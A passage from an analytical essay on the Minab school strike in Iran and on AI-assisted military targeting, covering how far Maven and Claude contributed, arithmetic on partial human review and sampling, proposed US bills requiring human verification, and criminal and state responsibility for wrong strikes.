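| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources, speaking to CNN | Plausible, but from one outlet |
| Staff relied too heavily on AI | Unnamed officials, speaking to Bloomberg | Uncertain, because it is unclear what they relied on it to do |

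### How far AI was a cause

The Iranians converted the building before Project Maven began in 2017, so AI did not create the wrong entry. Officials quoted by the New York Times in March called the strike "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives the fullest version of this explanation. Former military leaders said the base would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list the United States had compiled over decades. They said human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the last day or two before the attack. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that the language model Claude apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target.

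Outdated records were a problem long before AI. The Decoder reports that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

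Other writers think this account understates the software's role. Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that found the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. Natali Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog that such systems can quickly carry an old mistake through the whole process, and that the label "human error" is misleading when software has shaped what the humans see. She adds that when the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers are supposed to consult imagery from another agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, before a strike, a step that should have caught the mistake. On this view, AI increased the number of targets so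 much that officers no longer had time for that step.

These accounts can be reconciled. A program can rank an entry that was already wrong, which puts the entry on an "AI-generated" list even though no program misidentified anything. The record was wrong because the database was outdated, but it is still unclear why nobody noticed the error before the missiles were launched.

Lack of time is a weak excuse for not checking a building that had been on file for years. At five minutes per target, seven analysts could look at one recent image of each of 1,000 targets in one twelve-hour shift. Obtaining new images and resolving doubtful cases would take longer, but the planners had weeks, and AI did not reduce that time. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had the warnings and chose not to take the time to check.

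AI may also have contributed by making it possible to use a much longer list. If 7 per cent of the entries on a list are wrong, a force that can strike 100 targets in a day will hit about 7 wrong ones, and a force that can strike 1,000 will hit about 70. CSIS estimates that first-day capacity grew about tenfold, though that figure is probably too high. With a shorter list, commanders might never have reached one building on a naval base in Minab. AI would then have helped cause the strike, but so would any technology that sped up strikes without also speeding up the checks.

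Bloomberg's phrase "heavy reliance on AI" could mean that AI played a more direct role. Staff might not have checked for themselves because they assumed Maven had already merged the latest information on every site. No published evidence confirms this. The full investigation could settle it if it establishes whether Maven displayed the age of the intelligence and whether anyone opened a recent image of the building.

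### What has changed since

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

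For the Minab school, such a check might work as follows. The software detects that the latest image supporting an entry for a naval facility is seven years old, and compares the coordinates with public sources. One of them lists a primary school there. The software flags the conflict, and an analyst orders a new image, which shows a playground. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts had proposed this kind of comparison, using services such as Google Maps.

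Even an imperfect check could save a lot of work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian. The software flags 15 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980, or 5 per cent. Analysts then have 64 buildings to study closely instead of 1,000. If they recognise all 15, five civilian buildings remain among the 936 that the software did not flag. That would be a large improvement on 20, provided that commanders don't treat the 936 as verified.

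Public sources can also be incomplete or wrong. A village clinic may not be on any map, so the absence of a civilian label doesn't show that a building is military. An enemy could also label a barracks as a school. A conflict between sources should therefore lead someone to look at the building, but should not by itself add or remove a target. Public sources can also become unavailable just when a force needs them, as they did in Iran, where the government shut down the internet on the first day of the war.

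The changes are more useful to commanders who don't know their intelligence is old than to those who are in a hurry. If CNN's account is correct, the databases had already produced warnings about old intelligence, and commanders overrode them. More warnings won't help a commander willing to override them, and may make overrides more likely if many are false alarms. A stricter rule would suspend any target whose evidence is too old until someone adds a new image marked with its date. A commander could still override the suspension, but would have to sign for that particular building. The Pentagon says it has strengthened its refresh procedures, but it has not disclosed whether they work like this or how old it allows evidence to be.

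Maven also can't correct the authoritative database. This limit is sensible because a program with permission to edit the records could introduce mistakes far faster than any analyst. But it means that a warning in Maven might never reach the database, like the analyst's correct remark in 2019, which was entered in a tool that the official record did not draw on. Someone has to be responsible for answering each warning and for changing the database if the warning is right.

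### Whether one machine can verify another's target

If one program ranks a target and another approves it, the target is still unverified, because no person has examined the evidence. The second program may still be useful. The law arguably allows machines to gather information and compare sources, and a program that detects a playground in last week's image has checked the site's recent condition, which five reviews of the file did not do. But a program can't easily decide whether a building's present use makes it a military objective. The base at Minab had a school beside it, and other bases have clinics, shops and family housing, whose status depends on more than their appearance.

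The value of the second program depends mostly on its evidence. Two programs that both read MIDB will give the same result for the Minab building because both use the same wrong entry. A checking program needs evidence from outside the record, such as a new image, along with the date of that image. Without the date, an old picture copied into a new system will look like fresh confirmation.

A second program, like a second human reviewer, adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, even when it examines different evidence. Two programs trained on the same labelled images may both mistake painted sports lines for a parade ground. Using a different model for the second program may help, but only testing can show how often the two make the same mistakes.

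The wording of the question also matters. Giving a language model the file and asking "Is this still a naval facility?" suggests an answer. It would be better to give the model only the image and the coordinates, and ask what the building is used for. Staff could then compare its answer with the file.

Someone other than the developer should measure the results. Palantir builds the platform that ranks the targets and helped build the checks on them, so it has an interest in both appearing to work. An outside team could collect sites known to have changed use, put their old military entries into a test copy of the database, and count how many the software flags. The sites should include clinics, housing and factories, and some with no obvious playground. The Minab school would be a poor test, since the engineers changed the software with that case in mind.

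## How much unverified targeting is acceptable

When software nominates more targets than analysts can examine, a commander can leave the unexamined targets alone or attack them without verification. Campaigners, lawmakers and officials have backed rules that imply five different answers to what share of these targets a force may attack, though few have stated a share explicitly.

### Five answers

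The strictest position is that no unverified targeting is acceptable. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would end only once states had met several conditions, including ensuring that the systems run at a speed and scale their users can mentally cope with. Until then, it would be stricter than requiring a human check on every target, because it would seem to rule out acting on a machine-nominated target even after an analyst had examined it.

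The best argument for allowing no exceptions is that exceptions grow. Human Rights Watch warns that protection of civilians will gradually weaken as states get used to less human judgement and replace legal assessment with probabilities. In Gaza, according to one Israeli officer, staff lowered Lavender's cut-off on days when they ran short of targets. A permitted share of unverified targets would come under the same pressure. But a rule without exceptions is hard to apply to an incoming missile, which nobody has time to study. The briefing doesn't deal with that case because it leaves autonomous weapons to a separate treaty.

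A second group would make an exception for defence against incoming weapons. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a commander or operator to verify every target of an autonomous or AI-enabled system. The requirement would last five years and would exempt missile defence and other systems that intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces. One sponsor, Don Beyer, argues in *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that machines can't understand the value of human life or answer for their mistakes. The exception fits that argument fairly well, since destroying a missile normally kills nobody.

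The bill requires a check against a source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence", which is looser than the check against a non-AI source described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The source doesn't have to be recent or independent. People had typed in the old database entry for the school in Minab, so an officer who compared the machine's nomination with that entry could arguably have complied.

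Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a related rule for weapons that engage targets by themselves, which would give a human at least five seconds to decide. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds may be enough to notice that a radar track is behaving oddly. But the Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each name and added nothing, so five seconds would not be a safeguard for a target that needs research.

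A third answer is that the acceptable share of unverified targets should depend on the type of target and how many civilians are nearby. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes two Senate bills that lean this way. Chris Coons and Jack Reed's bill would sort AI capabilities by how much human judgement they need to reduce risks to life, and Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to people for extra review. Neither bill endorses unverified strikes, but both would give some outputs more human attention than others. The argument for this approach is that analysts are scarce, and time they spend confirming a transmitting radar can't be used to check a former clinic.

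Grading requires defining how much attention is enough, which lawmakers have mostly avoided doing. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Responsible Statecraft quotes an observer who objects that nearly the same phrase in another bill leaves "appropriate" undefined.

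Under the fourth answer, a force could leave any share of its targets unchecked once the machine made fewer mistakes than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers, partly because they don't need to shoot first to protect themselves and don't feel fear or anger. The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which Elissa Slotkin introduced in the U.S. Senate, contains a narrow version of this rule. It would let the defence secretary waive the requirement for human judgement over an autonomous weapon for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system was no more likely to go wrong than trained people "performing equivalent functions under equivalent conditions".

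The last answer is that unverified targeting is acceptable to whatever extent military necessity requires. American officials don't defend this position openly, because they insist that humans make the final decisions. The closest statement to it is a memo on AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He has also said that the department now treats barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

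Hegseth's argument about how fast to adopt AI also extends to targets, although a person could agree with him about adoption and still want analysts to check every target. An enemy who jams communications can cut a weapon off from its operators, and a weapon that must wait for approval is then useless. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tighter rules, calls this the strongest operational case for taking people out of the decision. It adds that nobody can recall the weapon while it is cut off.

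Military necessity is a poor general rule for skipping verification because the law already accounts for it. The duty to verify covers only what is feasible, and feasibility includes military considerations, so a commander who cites necessity to skip a feasible check counts it twice. The Pentagon's own position still leaves the law as a limit. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the government now requires AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their products. A human rights expert quoted in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* argues that focusing solely on maximum lethality is incompatible with protecting civilians.

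### The arithmetic of partial review

Suppose a program nominates N targets, of which a share e are wrong. People examine a share v of them, chosen at random, and catch a fraction c of the wrong ones they examine. If the force attacks everything they don't reject, the number of wrong strikes is

N·e·(1 − v·c).

The reviewers also reject a fraction r of the lawful targets they examine, or N·(1 − e)·v·r lawful targets in total. The table uses 1,000 nominations, an error share of 10 per cent and a false rejection rate of 5 per cent. As in earlier examples, a correct strike has a benefit of B and a wrong strike has a harm of 9B.

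| Policy | v | c | Wrong strikes | Lawful targets lost | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody reviews anything | 0 | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Cursory check of every target | 100% | 5% | 95 | 45 | 0 |
| Real check of half | 50% | 50% | 75 | About 23 | About 200B |
| Real check of every target | 100% | 50% | 50 | 45 | 405B |

A force that properly examined half of its 1,000 targets would make 20 fewer wrong strikes than one that gave every target a cursory check. However, it would have to admit that it had attacked 500 targets nobody looked at, while the other force could truthfully say that people had reviewed all of its targets. The share of targets reviewed is therefore close to meaningless without the share of errors that reviewers catch, because the number of wrong strikes depends on the product of the two. If the cursory reviewers saw only the machine's label, all of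 their targets were unverified too.

Whether a force with few analysts should concentrate them on fewer targets depends on how the share of errors they catch grows with the time spent on each target. Concentrating them is better if an analyst needs ten minutes to open and read a file before noticing anything wrong, because one-minute reviews would catch nothing. But if a ten-second look at a photograph finds most of the errors, it is better to give every target ten seconds.

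Which targets analysts examine matters just as much. Suppose the 1,000 nominations are 500 vehicles, of which 2 per cent are wrong, and 500 buildings, of which 18 per cent are wrong, so the overall error share is still 10 per cent. If analysts with a catch rate of 50 per cent examine half the list at random, 75 wrong targets remain. If they examine only the buildings, 55 remain, and if they examine only the vehicles, 95 remain. This is the best argument for grading, since the same amount of work prevents 45 wrong strikes when analysts examine the buildings and only 5 when they examine the vehicles.

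Grading can fail badly, however, if staff sort targets by how the record describes them. The Minab school was on file as part of a naval base, so a rule that required careful review for schools but not for military buildings would have let it through without careful review. Staff would do better to sort by the age of the evidence, how easily that kind of target changes use, and how many people a mistake would kill.

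Delay is another cost. Some lawful targets get away while analysts are looking at them, which has the same effect as rejecting them. If q is the share of lawful targets that a review loses either way, and C is the harm done by a wrong strike, the review is worth having when

e·c·C > (1 − e)·q·B.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the program's targets are wrong (e), that review catches half of those errors (c), and that a wrongful strike does nine times as much harm as a lawful strike does good (C = 9B). Review then does more good than harm unless it causes more than half of the lawful targets to be lost. If only 1 per cent of the program's targets are wrong, that limit falls from half to about 4.5 per cent. More accurate software therefore weakens the case for review, especially for moving targets, which are more likely to be lost during the delay.

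A force would need to record these numbers to use the formula, and Congress may not get them. The House bill would require the Pentagon to report how far its procedures had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. That would combine the wrong strikes that reviewers stopped with the lawful ones they blocked, so Congress couldn't tell how many of the attacks should have been held back.

### What a sample can establish

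A commander who can't examine every target could examine a random sample and rely on the result for the rest. Suppose analysts check 300 randomly chosen targets from a long list and find no errors. If 1 per cent of the list were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The commander can therefore be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the list is wrong.

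If a checked sample of targets contains no errors, the upper limit on the list's error share is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. A sample of 60 gives a limit of about 5 per cent, 300 gives about 1 per cent, and 3,000 gives about 0.1 per cent. The length of the list hardly matters unless it is short. For a list of 1,000, a sample of about 260 would be enough for the 1 per cent limit, instead of 300. A single error in a sample of 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

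Checking 300 targets at half an hour each takes 150 hours, or about 13 analysts working one twelve-hour shift. That is far less work than checking 13,000 targets, the number struck in Iran. But an error rate of just under 1 per cent on a list that long would still mean up to 130 wrong strikes.

The result depends on how many errors the analysts catch. If they catch only half of the errors in the targets they check, 300 clean results put the true error share below 2 per cent instead of 1. If they catch only 5 per cent, the limit is nearly 20 per cent. If they compare each target with the database that the machine used, they will miss every outdated record, and the sample cannot be used to estimate how many there are.

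A target list can also meet the overall error limit when most of the targets in one group are wrong. Suppose a list of 10,000 targets includes 100 buildings on former military land, 80 of which are now civilian, and has no other errors. The overall error rate is 0.8 per cent, which is within the limit, but four out of five attacks on those buildings would be mistakes. A sample of 300 targets would contain only about three of the buildings. Staff can deal with this by sampling each risky group separately. They shouldn't save time by checking 30 buildings on each of ten randomly chosen bases, because buildings on the same base tend to be wrong together, so the 300 checks may be worth little more than ten independent ones.

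A sample also goes out of date, as the Israeli army's check of Lavender's names did once staff lowered the cut-off. New software, a new front or an enemy who has started using decoys can also invalidate a sample. A commander who keeps drawing new samples until one has no errors gets no assurance either, since a list that is 1 per cent wrong has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

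Even a perfect sample shows only how often the method is right. That helps establish the reliability of the source, which is one part of verification, but it does not verify any target outside the sample. For example, it adds no evidence about whether a particular warehouse still holds missile parts. If an analyst could find that out in five minutes, the check was feasible, and the method's good average does not remove the duty to make it.

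L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example of the same gap in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). He imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Any given spectator is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, but most people think a court would be wrong to make him pay on that basis, because none of the evidence is about him in particular. A probability of 99 per cent is far more persuasive than 50.1 per cent, which is a fair objection to the comparison when nobody can obtain individual evidence, but when somebody can, citing the higher probability looks more like an excuse for not obtaining that evidence.

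### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

The argument for leaving targets to a more accurate machine depends on four premises:

1. The machine makes fewer mistakes than people, measured in a comparable way.
2. It will perform as well in the coming operation as it did when testers measured it.
3. Adding a human review would not improve the results, or would make them worse.
4. What matters morally is the total harm, and not whether a person examined each target.

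If all four hold, a human check costs something and achieves nothing.

Slotkin's bill sets roughly the right test by comparing people and machines on equivalent functions under equivalent conditions. But it relies on a "documented error rate" for people, and there is little public evidence on that. Just Security cites a finding that analysts correctly identified 84 per cent of tanks, but this figure does not include how often they mistook something else for a tank. Shoker and Dorsey add that existing tests provide little evidence about how AI systems behave under time pressure in a military hierarchy.

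The bill also counts results "inconsistent with commander intent", but a strike can match that intent and still hit an unlawful target. The commanders in the Iran campaign apparently intended to hit the building in Minab, because it was on their list. A weapon that flew there by itself and destroyed it would have done what they intended. The bill separately requires test results on misidentified targets, but whether a wrongly listed school would count as one depends on who decides the correct label for each target in the test.

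People also disagree about which humans the machine has to outperform. Stanley told Congress that before Maven, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Software that outperforms an exhausted analyst may not outperform a rested one with a proper file. The fair comparison is with the rested analyst if the force could hire more analysts and shorten their shifts, and with the tired one if it has no one else.

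Woodcock and Dorsey object to asking whether the machine outperforms error-prone humans. They argue that people and AI systems produce outcomes together, so the comparison leaves out how the two interact. This is a strong objection to treating the machine's test score as the error rate of a whole targeting staff. It is a weaker objection to proposals to remove the reviewers altogether, because the machine's own error rate is then close to the one that matters.

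Stable performance is harder to assume for modern AI than for older defensive systems such as Aegis, which follow fixed rules that engineers can trace. Models that learn from data can get much worse without warning when conditions change. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston that would do poorly over Russia or Germany. Human Rights Watch cautions that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

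Kane and Chaudhry point out that generative models change constantly, which makes testing a system once and deploying it forever obsolete. They add that the Pentagon's January strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. Adopting a new model each month would mean repeating the comparison each time. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), another U.S. Senate bill, would require retesting after any significant software update or change of environment.

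The enemy's reaction is the hardest change to test for in advance. Once an enemy learns that a force attacks whatever its software labels a launcher, it has a reason to make harmless things look like launchers. Continuous sampling would help if people check the sampled targets before the strike and can halt attacks on the rest. Checking only afterward exposes the people living there to errors the force hasn't yet found.

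The experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled show that people often worsen the results of a machine that outperforms them. But a reviewer who can only reject targets can't add a wrong strike to a fixed list, and does harm only by rejecting lawful ones. Suppose 1 per cent of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and a poor reviewer catches 20 per cent of those while rejecting 10 per cent of the rest. The review prevents 2 wrong strikes and blocks 99 lawful ones, for a net loss of 81B with the usual values.

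Much of the benefit of review can also disappear if the commander has a quota. In the original list of 1,000, a real check of every target removes 50 wrong ones and 45 lawful ones. If the commander fills the 95 empty places with the next names in the ranking, and 39 per cent of those are wrong, this adds about 37 wrong targets, so the list contains about 87 instead of 50. The reviewers did nothing wrong, and replacing them with a machine would not help.

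This premise requires evidence that no feasible review would do better, not just that current reviewers perform badly. That includes reviews in which analysts look at a fresh image or a source the machine never had. The premise seems very unlikely to hold for a decade-old building file, but it is much more plausible for a radar contact that a computer can measure and a sailor can't.

Many people will reject the premise about total harm because they think an attacker owes something to each person it might kill. A man whom a machine mistakes for a fighter has a complaint even if analysts would have made more mistakes about other people. One can answer that every civilian who doesn't yet know who the victims will be should prefer the more accurate method, because it lowers everyone's risk. This is a good answer when the risk falls for everyone, but it may rise for some, such as civil defence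 workers whose phone records resemble a militant's.

### More accurate and more deadly

For people who judge targeting by total harm, the number of strikes also matters. A force that halves its error rate but attacks three times as many targets will make 50 per cent more wrong strikes. Correct strikes add to the total harm when they kill bystanders. In the next example, each wrong strike kills three civilians, and one bystander dies for every five correct strikes.

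| | With analysts | With better software and more strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets attacked | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Error share | 10% | 4% |
| Wrong strikes | 100 | 200 |
| Civilians killed in wrong strikes | 300 | 600 |
| Bystanders killed in correct strikes | 180 | 960 |
| Total civilian deaths | 480 | 1,560 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.48 | 0.31 |

With the software, each strike kills about a third fewer civilians, but there are so many more strikes that total civilian deaths more than triple. Even if the software never misidentified anyone, strikes at this pace would kill 1,000 civilians.

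Increases of this size are plausible. Kane and Chaudhry cite the book *Project Maven* for a pace of 5,000 targets a day, and Woodcock and Dorsey mention reports that the Pentagon aims to generate up to 1,000 an hour. At 1,000 an hour, a program that was 99 per cent accurate would nominate 240 wrong targets a day, compared with 100 for a staff that was 90 per cent accurate but could nominate only 1,000 targets a day.

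Supporters of faster targeting reply that delay also leads to deaths. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. He was talking mainly about terrorism, where an unread message may contain the plan for an attack. A faster campaign may also end sooner, and in long wars civilians die from many causes besides air strikes.

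Suppose a force could attack 13,000 targets in 13 days without review or in 38 days with it. If 10 per cent of the targets were wrong and reviewers caught half of those errors, review would prevent 650 wrong strikes. At three civilian deaths per strike, that would save 1,950 civilians. The extra 25 days would cancel that gain if the war killed 78 civilians a day in other ways. Some wars kill many more than that, so the argument that review could increase civilian deaths by prolonging a war deserves serious consideration.

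This argument rests on two assumptions that are often false. The first is that the additional strikes shorten the war. In Gaza, the Gospel reportedly helped the campaign continue without interruption, which is nearly the opposite. The second is that review has to cause the delay. At half an hour per target, reviewing 13,000 targets takes 6,500 hours, which 42 analysts working twelve-hour shifts could complete within the 13 days. A government that can afford 13,000 strikes can probably afford 42 more analysts, or several times that number if the work is harder.

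Better review only partly answers the scale objection. If people checked all 5,000 targets in the example and caught every mistake, nearly 1,000 bystanders would still die. A force that justifies its software by the lives it saves should therefore state how many more targets it expects to attack, and count the bystanders those additional attacks would kill.

### Four hard cases

The results of the condition for a worthwhile review vary widely by target. The inputs in this table are illustrative. The error shares for the man and the building come from earlier examples, as does the assumption that a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good.

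| Target | Error share | Catch rate | Largest loss of lawful targets worth accepting | Likely loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile approaching a ship | 0.1% | 50% | 0.5% | Nearly all |
| Tank column in open desert | 1% | 90% | 8% | Under 1% |
| Named man in a flat | 19% | 70% | More than 100% | Perhaps 30% |
| Building on an old list | 7% | 80% | 54% | About 5% |

A ship's crew that stops to examine the evidence for an incoming missile will probably be hit, so a rule that always requires verification fails in this case. The other four positions can all allow the crew to fire without verifying the target, but they differ on how far that permission extends.

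The House bill exempts missile defence systems, whatever they fire at. That exemption would probably have covered the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, as well as the mistake by the *Vincennes*, which was an Aegis ship. An exemption for fast objects on a collision course would be narrower, although it could also fail if a computer misclassified a jet as a missile. Gillibrand's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines "local defense" as the defence of a specifically defined area or a high-value physical asset. That definition, combined with a limit on the type of object, would make a better boundary. The crew would then do most of their verification beforehand, for example by finding out which friendly aircraft and civilian flights will be nearby.

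The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* reports that a Senate bill called the HALO Act would exempt mines as well as certain defensive systems. The missile case does not support exempting mines, because a mine may be defensive but can remain in place for months and then kill whoever steps on it.

The case for relying on software alone is strongest for a tank column, since tanks are military by nature, few civilians are nearby and a column is hard to confuse with anything else. But an analyst can recognise thirty tanks in an image in ten seconds, while the column moves perhaps a hundred metres, so skipping the check because the software is accurate would save very little time. The analyst might also notice something the software doesn't report, such as a white flag, an ally's markings, or a line of refugees' cars close behind.

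If the enemy has jammed the link and the weapon can't send a picture, people have to decide before launch whether everything the weapon could reach is a lawful target. That may be true of a desert they have watched all morning. Of all targets on land, a commander could probably best defend leaving some of the targets there individually unchecked, with random samples checked whenever the link works and strict limits on the area and time.

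The named man in a flat is at the other extreme. The 19 per cent error share covers both wrong names and phones used by someone else. The force is therefore 81 per cent certain, which is below its own 90 per cent threshold, so it would do better to call off the strike than to make it unchecked. This is why the table shows a limit above 100 per cent: a review would be worth having even if every real fighter escaped during it, and many who left the flat would come back.

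The claim that a machine is more accurate doesn't settle this case, because checking it requires knowing whether the dead man was a fighter, and often nobody can establish that afterwards. The House bill's second source might not help either. An intercepted call is not AI-generated, but if the man has given his phone to his brother, the call will point to the same wrong flat. The appeal to necessity is strongest when the man is a senior commander about to order an attack. But his importance doesn't make it more likely that he is the person in the flat, so a fixed minimum level of certainty should still apply.

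Necessity is the only argument that could excuse striking a building on an old target list without checking it first, and it is a weak one because the building will still be there tomorrow. The machine's accuracy is irrelevant, since a program could read an outdated file as well as the best human analyst and still send a missile into a school.

Regular maintenance of the list would not be enough either. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said they worked far more slowly than that and had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. Even if they had kept to the schedule, some targets would have been out of date. If 1 per cent of military buildings pass into civilian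 use each year, about 50 of every 1,000 buildings last checked five years ago would have changed. A commander who expects the enemy to empty a particular warehouse tonight has a reason to move it to the front of the queue, where an analyst can look at a recent image within minutes.

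## Who is responsible when an unchecked target is wrong

Some people would insist on having a person review a program's targets even if the review saved no lives, whether because the program made hardly any mistakes or because the reviewers missed the ones it made. They want somebody to be able to answer for a strike that kills the wrong person, which a program can't do. Governments in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". According to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), those governments have paid much less attention to how a person would answer for a violation in practice.

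In a hypothetical case, an officer receives a list of 200 men whom a program has rated as fighters. His staff have checked a sample, so he knows that about one name in ten is wrong. They have a week to check the rest, but he approves the whole list the same day without opening a file. One strike hits the home of a teacher with no ties to any armed group and kills him, his wife and their children.

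### Whether the officer committed a crime

A war crime has a material element, which is what the person did, and a mental element, which is what they intended or knew. When an unchecked target is wrong, the mental element is harder to prove, and two treaties define it differently.

Under Additional Protocol I, an attack on civilians is a war crime if the attacker acts "wilfully" and the attack causes death or serious injury. The ICRC reads "wilfully" as including recklessness, and international tribunals have agreed, although some lawyers dispute this. A reckless person foresees a harmful result and takes an unjustifiable risk of causing it. The officer foresaw a 10 per cent risk for each man, and he had a week to check and no good reason not to. If recklessness is enough, he could well be guilty.

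Under the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians can be a war crime even if nobody dies, but the attacker must direct the attack at civilians "intentionally". Many scholars think this rules out recklessness. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the court confirmed this reading in the Katanga case, whereas Bo and colleagues treat it as unsettled whether foreseeing and accepting a result could be enough.

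The officer would say that he was aiming at fighters and thought each man was 90 per cent likely to be one. A prosecutor could reply that the Statute's general definition of intent includes knowing that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If the errors were independent, the chance that all 200 names were right was 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. The officer was practically certain that approving the list would send strikes against about 20 civilians, though he didn't know which men they were. The verdict could therefore depend on whether the court treated his approval as one act or as 200. Targeting rules generally apply to each attack separately, which helps him. But under that reading, an officer who was nearly certain that his approval would kill civilians could have each strike judged as a separate 10 per cent risk, as long as he didn't find out which men were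 civilians.

No court seems to have faced this question. Bo (2025) wrote in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting. She expects such cases to depend less on direct intent and more on which risks the user could foresee and understand. In earlier work, summarised in the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she argued that most people working with such machines might not even meet the standard of foreseeing and accepting the harm, because automation changes the conditions in which they think. That argument would help a tired analyst who trusted a score more than it would help an officer who knew the error rate. The United States and Israel have joined neither treaty, so a prosecution of their officers would most likely depend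 on national law.

An honest mistake is not a war crime under either treaty, even if it is careless. If the officer had sincerely believed that every name was right, he would be like a soldier who fires at a civilian vehicle because he thinks it is a tank. His failure to verify the names would break the law of war, but neither treaty makes that failure a crime in itself, and a prosecutor could use it only as evidence of intent. Some countries prosecute certain negligent war crimes, and others treat the negligence as a disciplinary offence. In a country that does neither, an officer who has a sample checked and learns that a tenth of the list is wrong is in more legal danger than one who never has the list checked.

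### His commander and his government

Suppose a general had told the officer's headquarters to stop opening files. Under the Rome Statute, commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But this liability requires a crime by a subordinate, so if the officer made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the general to prevent. Some writers compare an autonomous weapon to a subordinate, but a program can't form criminal intent, so its error can't replace the officer's crime as the basis for the general's liability. A prosecutor could instead charge the general with ordering the attacks, but would then have to prove what the general intended or knew.

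State responsibility avoids this problem because it doesn't require a guilty individual. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation, and an officer's official acts are attributable to the state. His country broke its duty to take feasible steps to verify the targets, since his staff had a week to check them and didn't use it. It arguably broke the duty for the 180 or so real fighters too, because the duty doesn't depend on whether a check would have found a mistake. Bo and colleagues point out that state responsibility also suits the way armed forces work, because many people share the job of complying with the law and a failure may consist of omissions by several of them.

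Enforcement is weak because states largely investigate their own forces, and outside investigators usually depend on those states for evidence. Woodcock and Dorsey write that relying on information a force knows to be outdated, as US forces reportedly did at Minab, is arguably reckless disregard for civilians rather than a genuine accident. The Pentagon's inquiry could help settle that, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

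### The responsibility gap

Even if the government compensated the teacher's relatives, they might want a person to answer for his death. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that weapons controlled by sophisticated AI would leave no such person:

1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't if they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it learns from experience and so acts in ways they could neither predict nor control.
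3. The commanding officer can't, because the weapon chose the target and the officer's orders didn't determine its choice.
4. The machine can't, because holding it responsible would mean punishing it, and it can't suffer.
5. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

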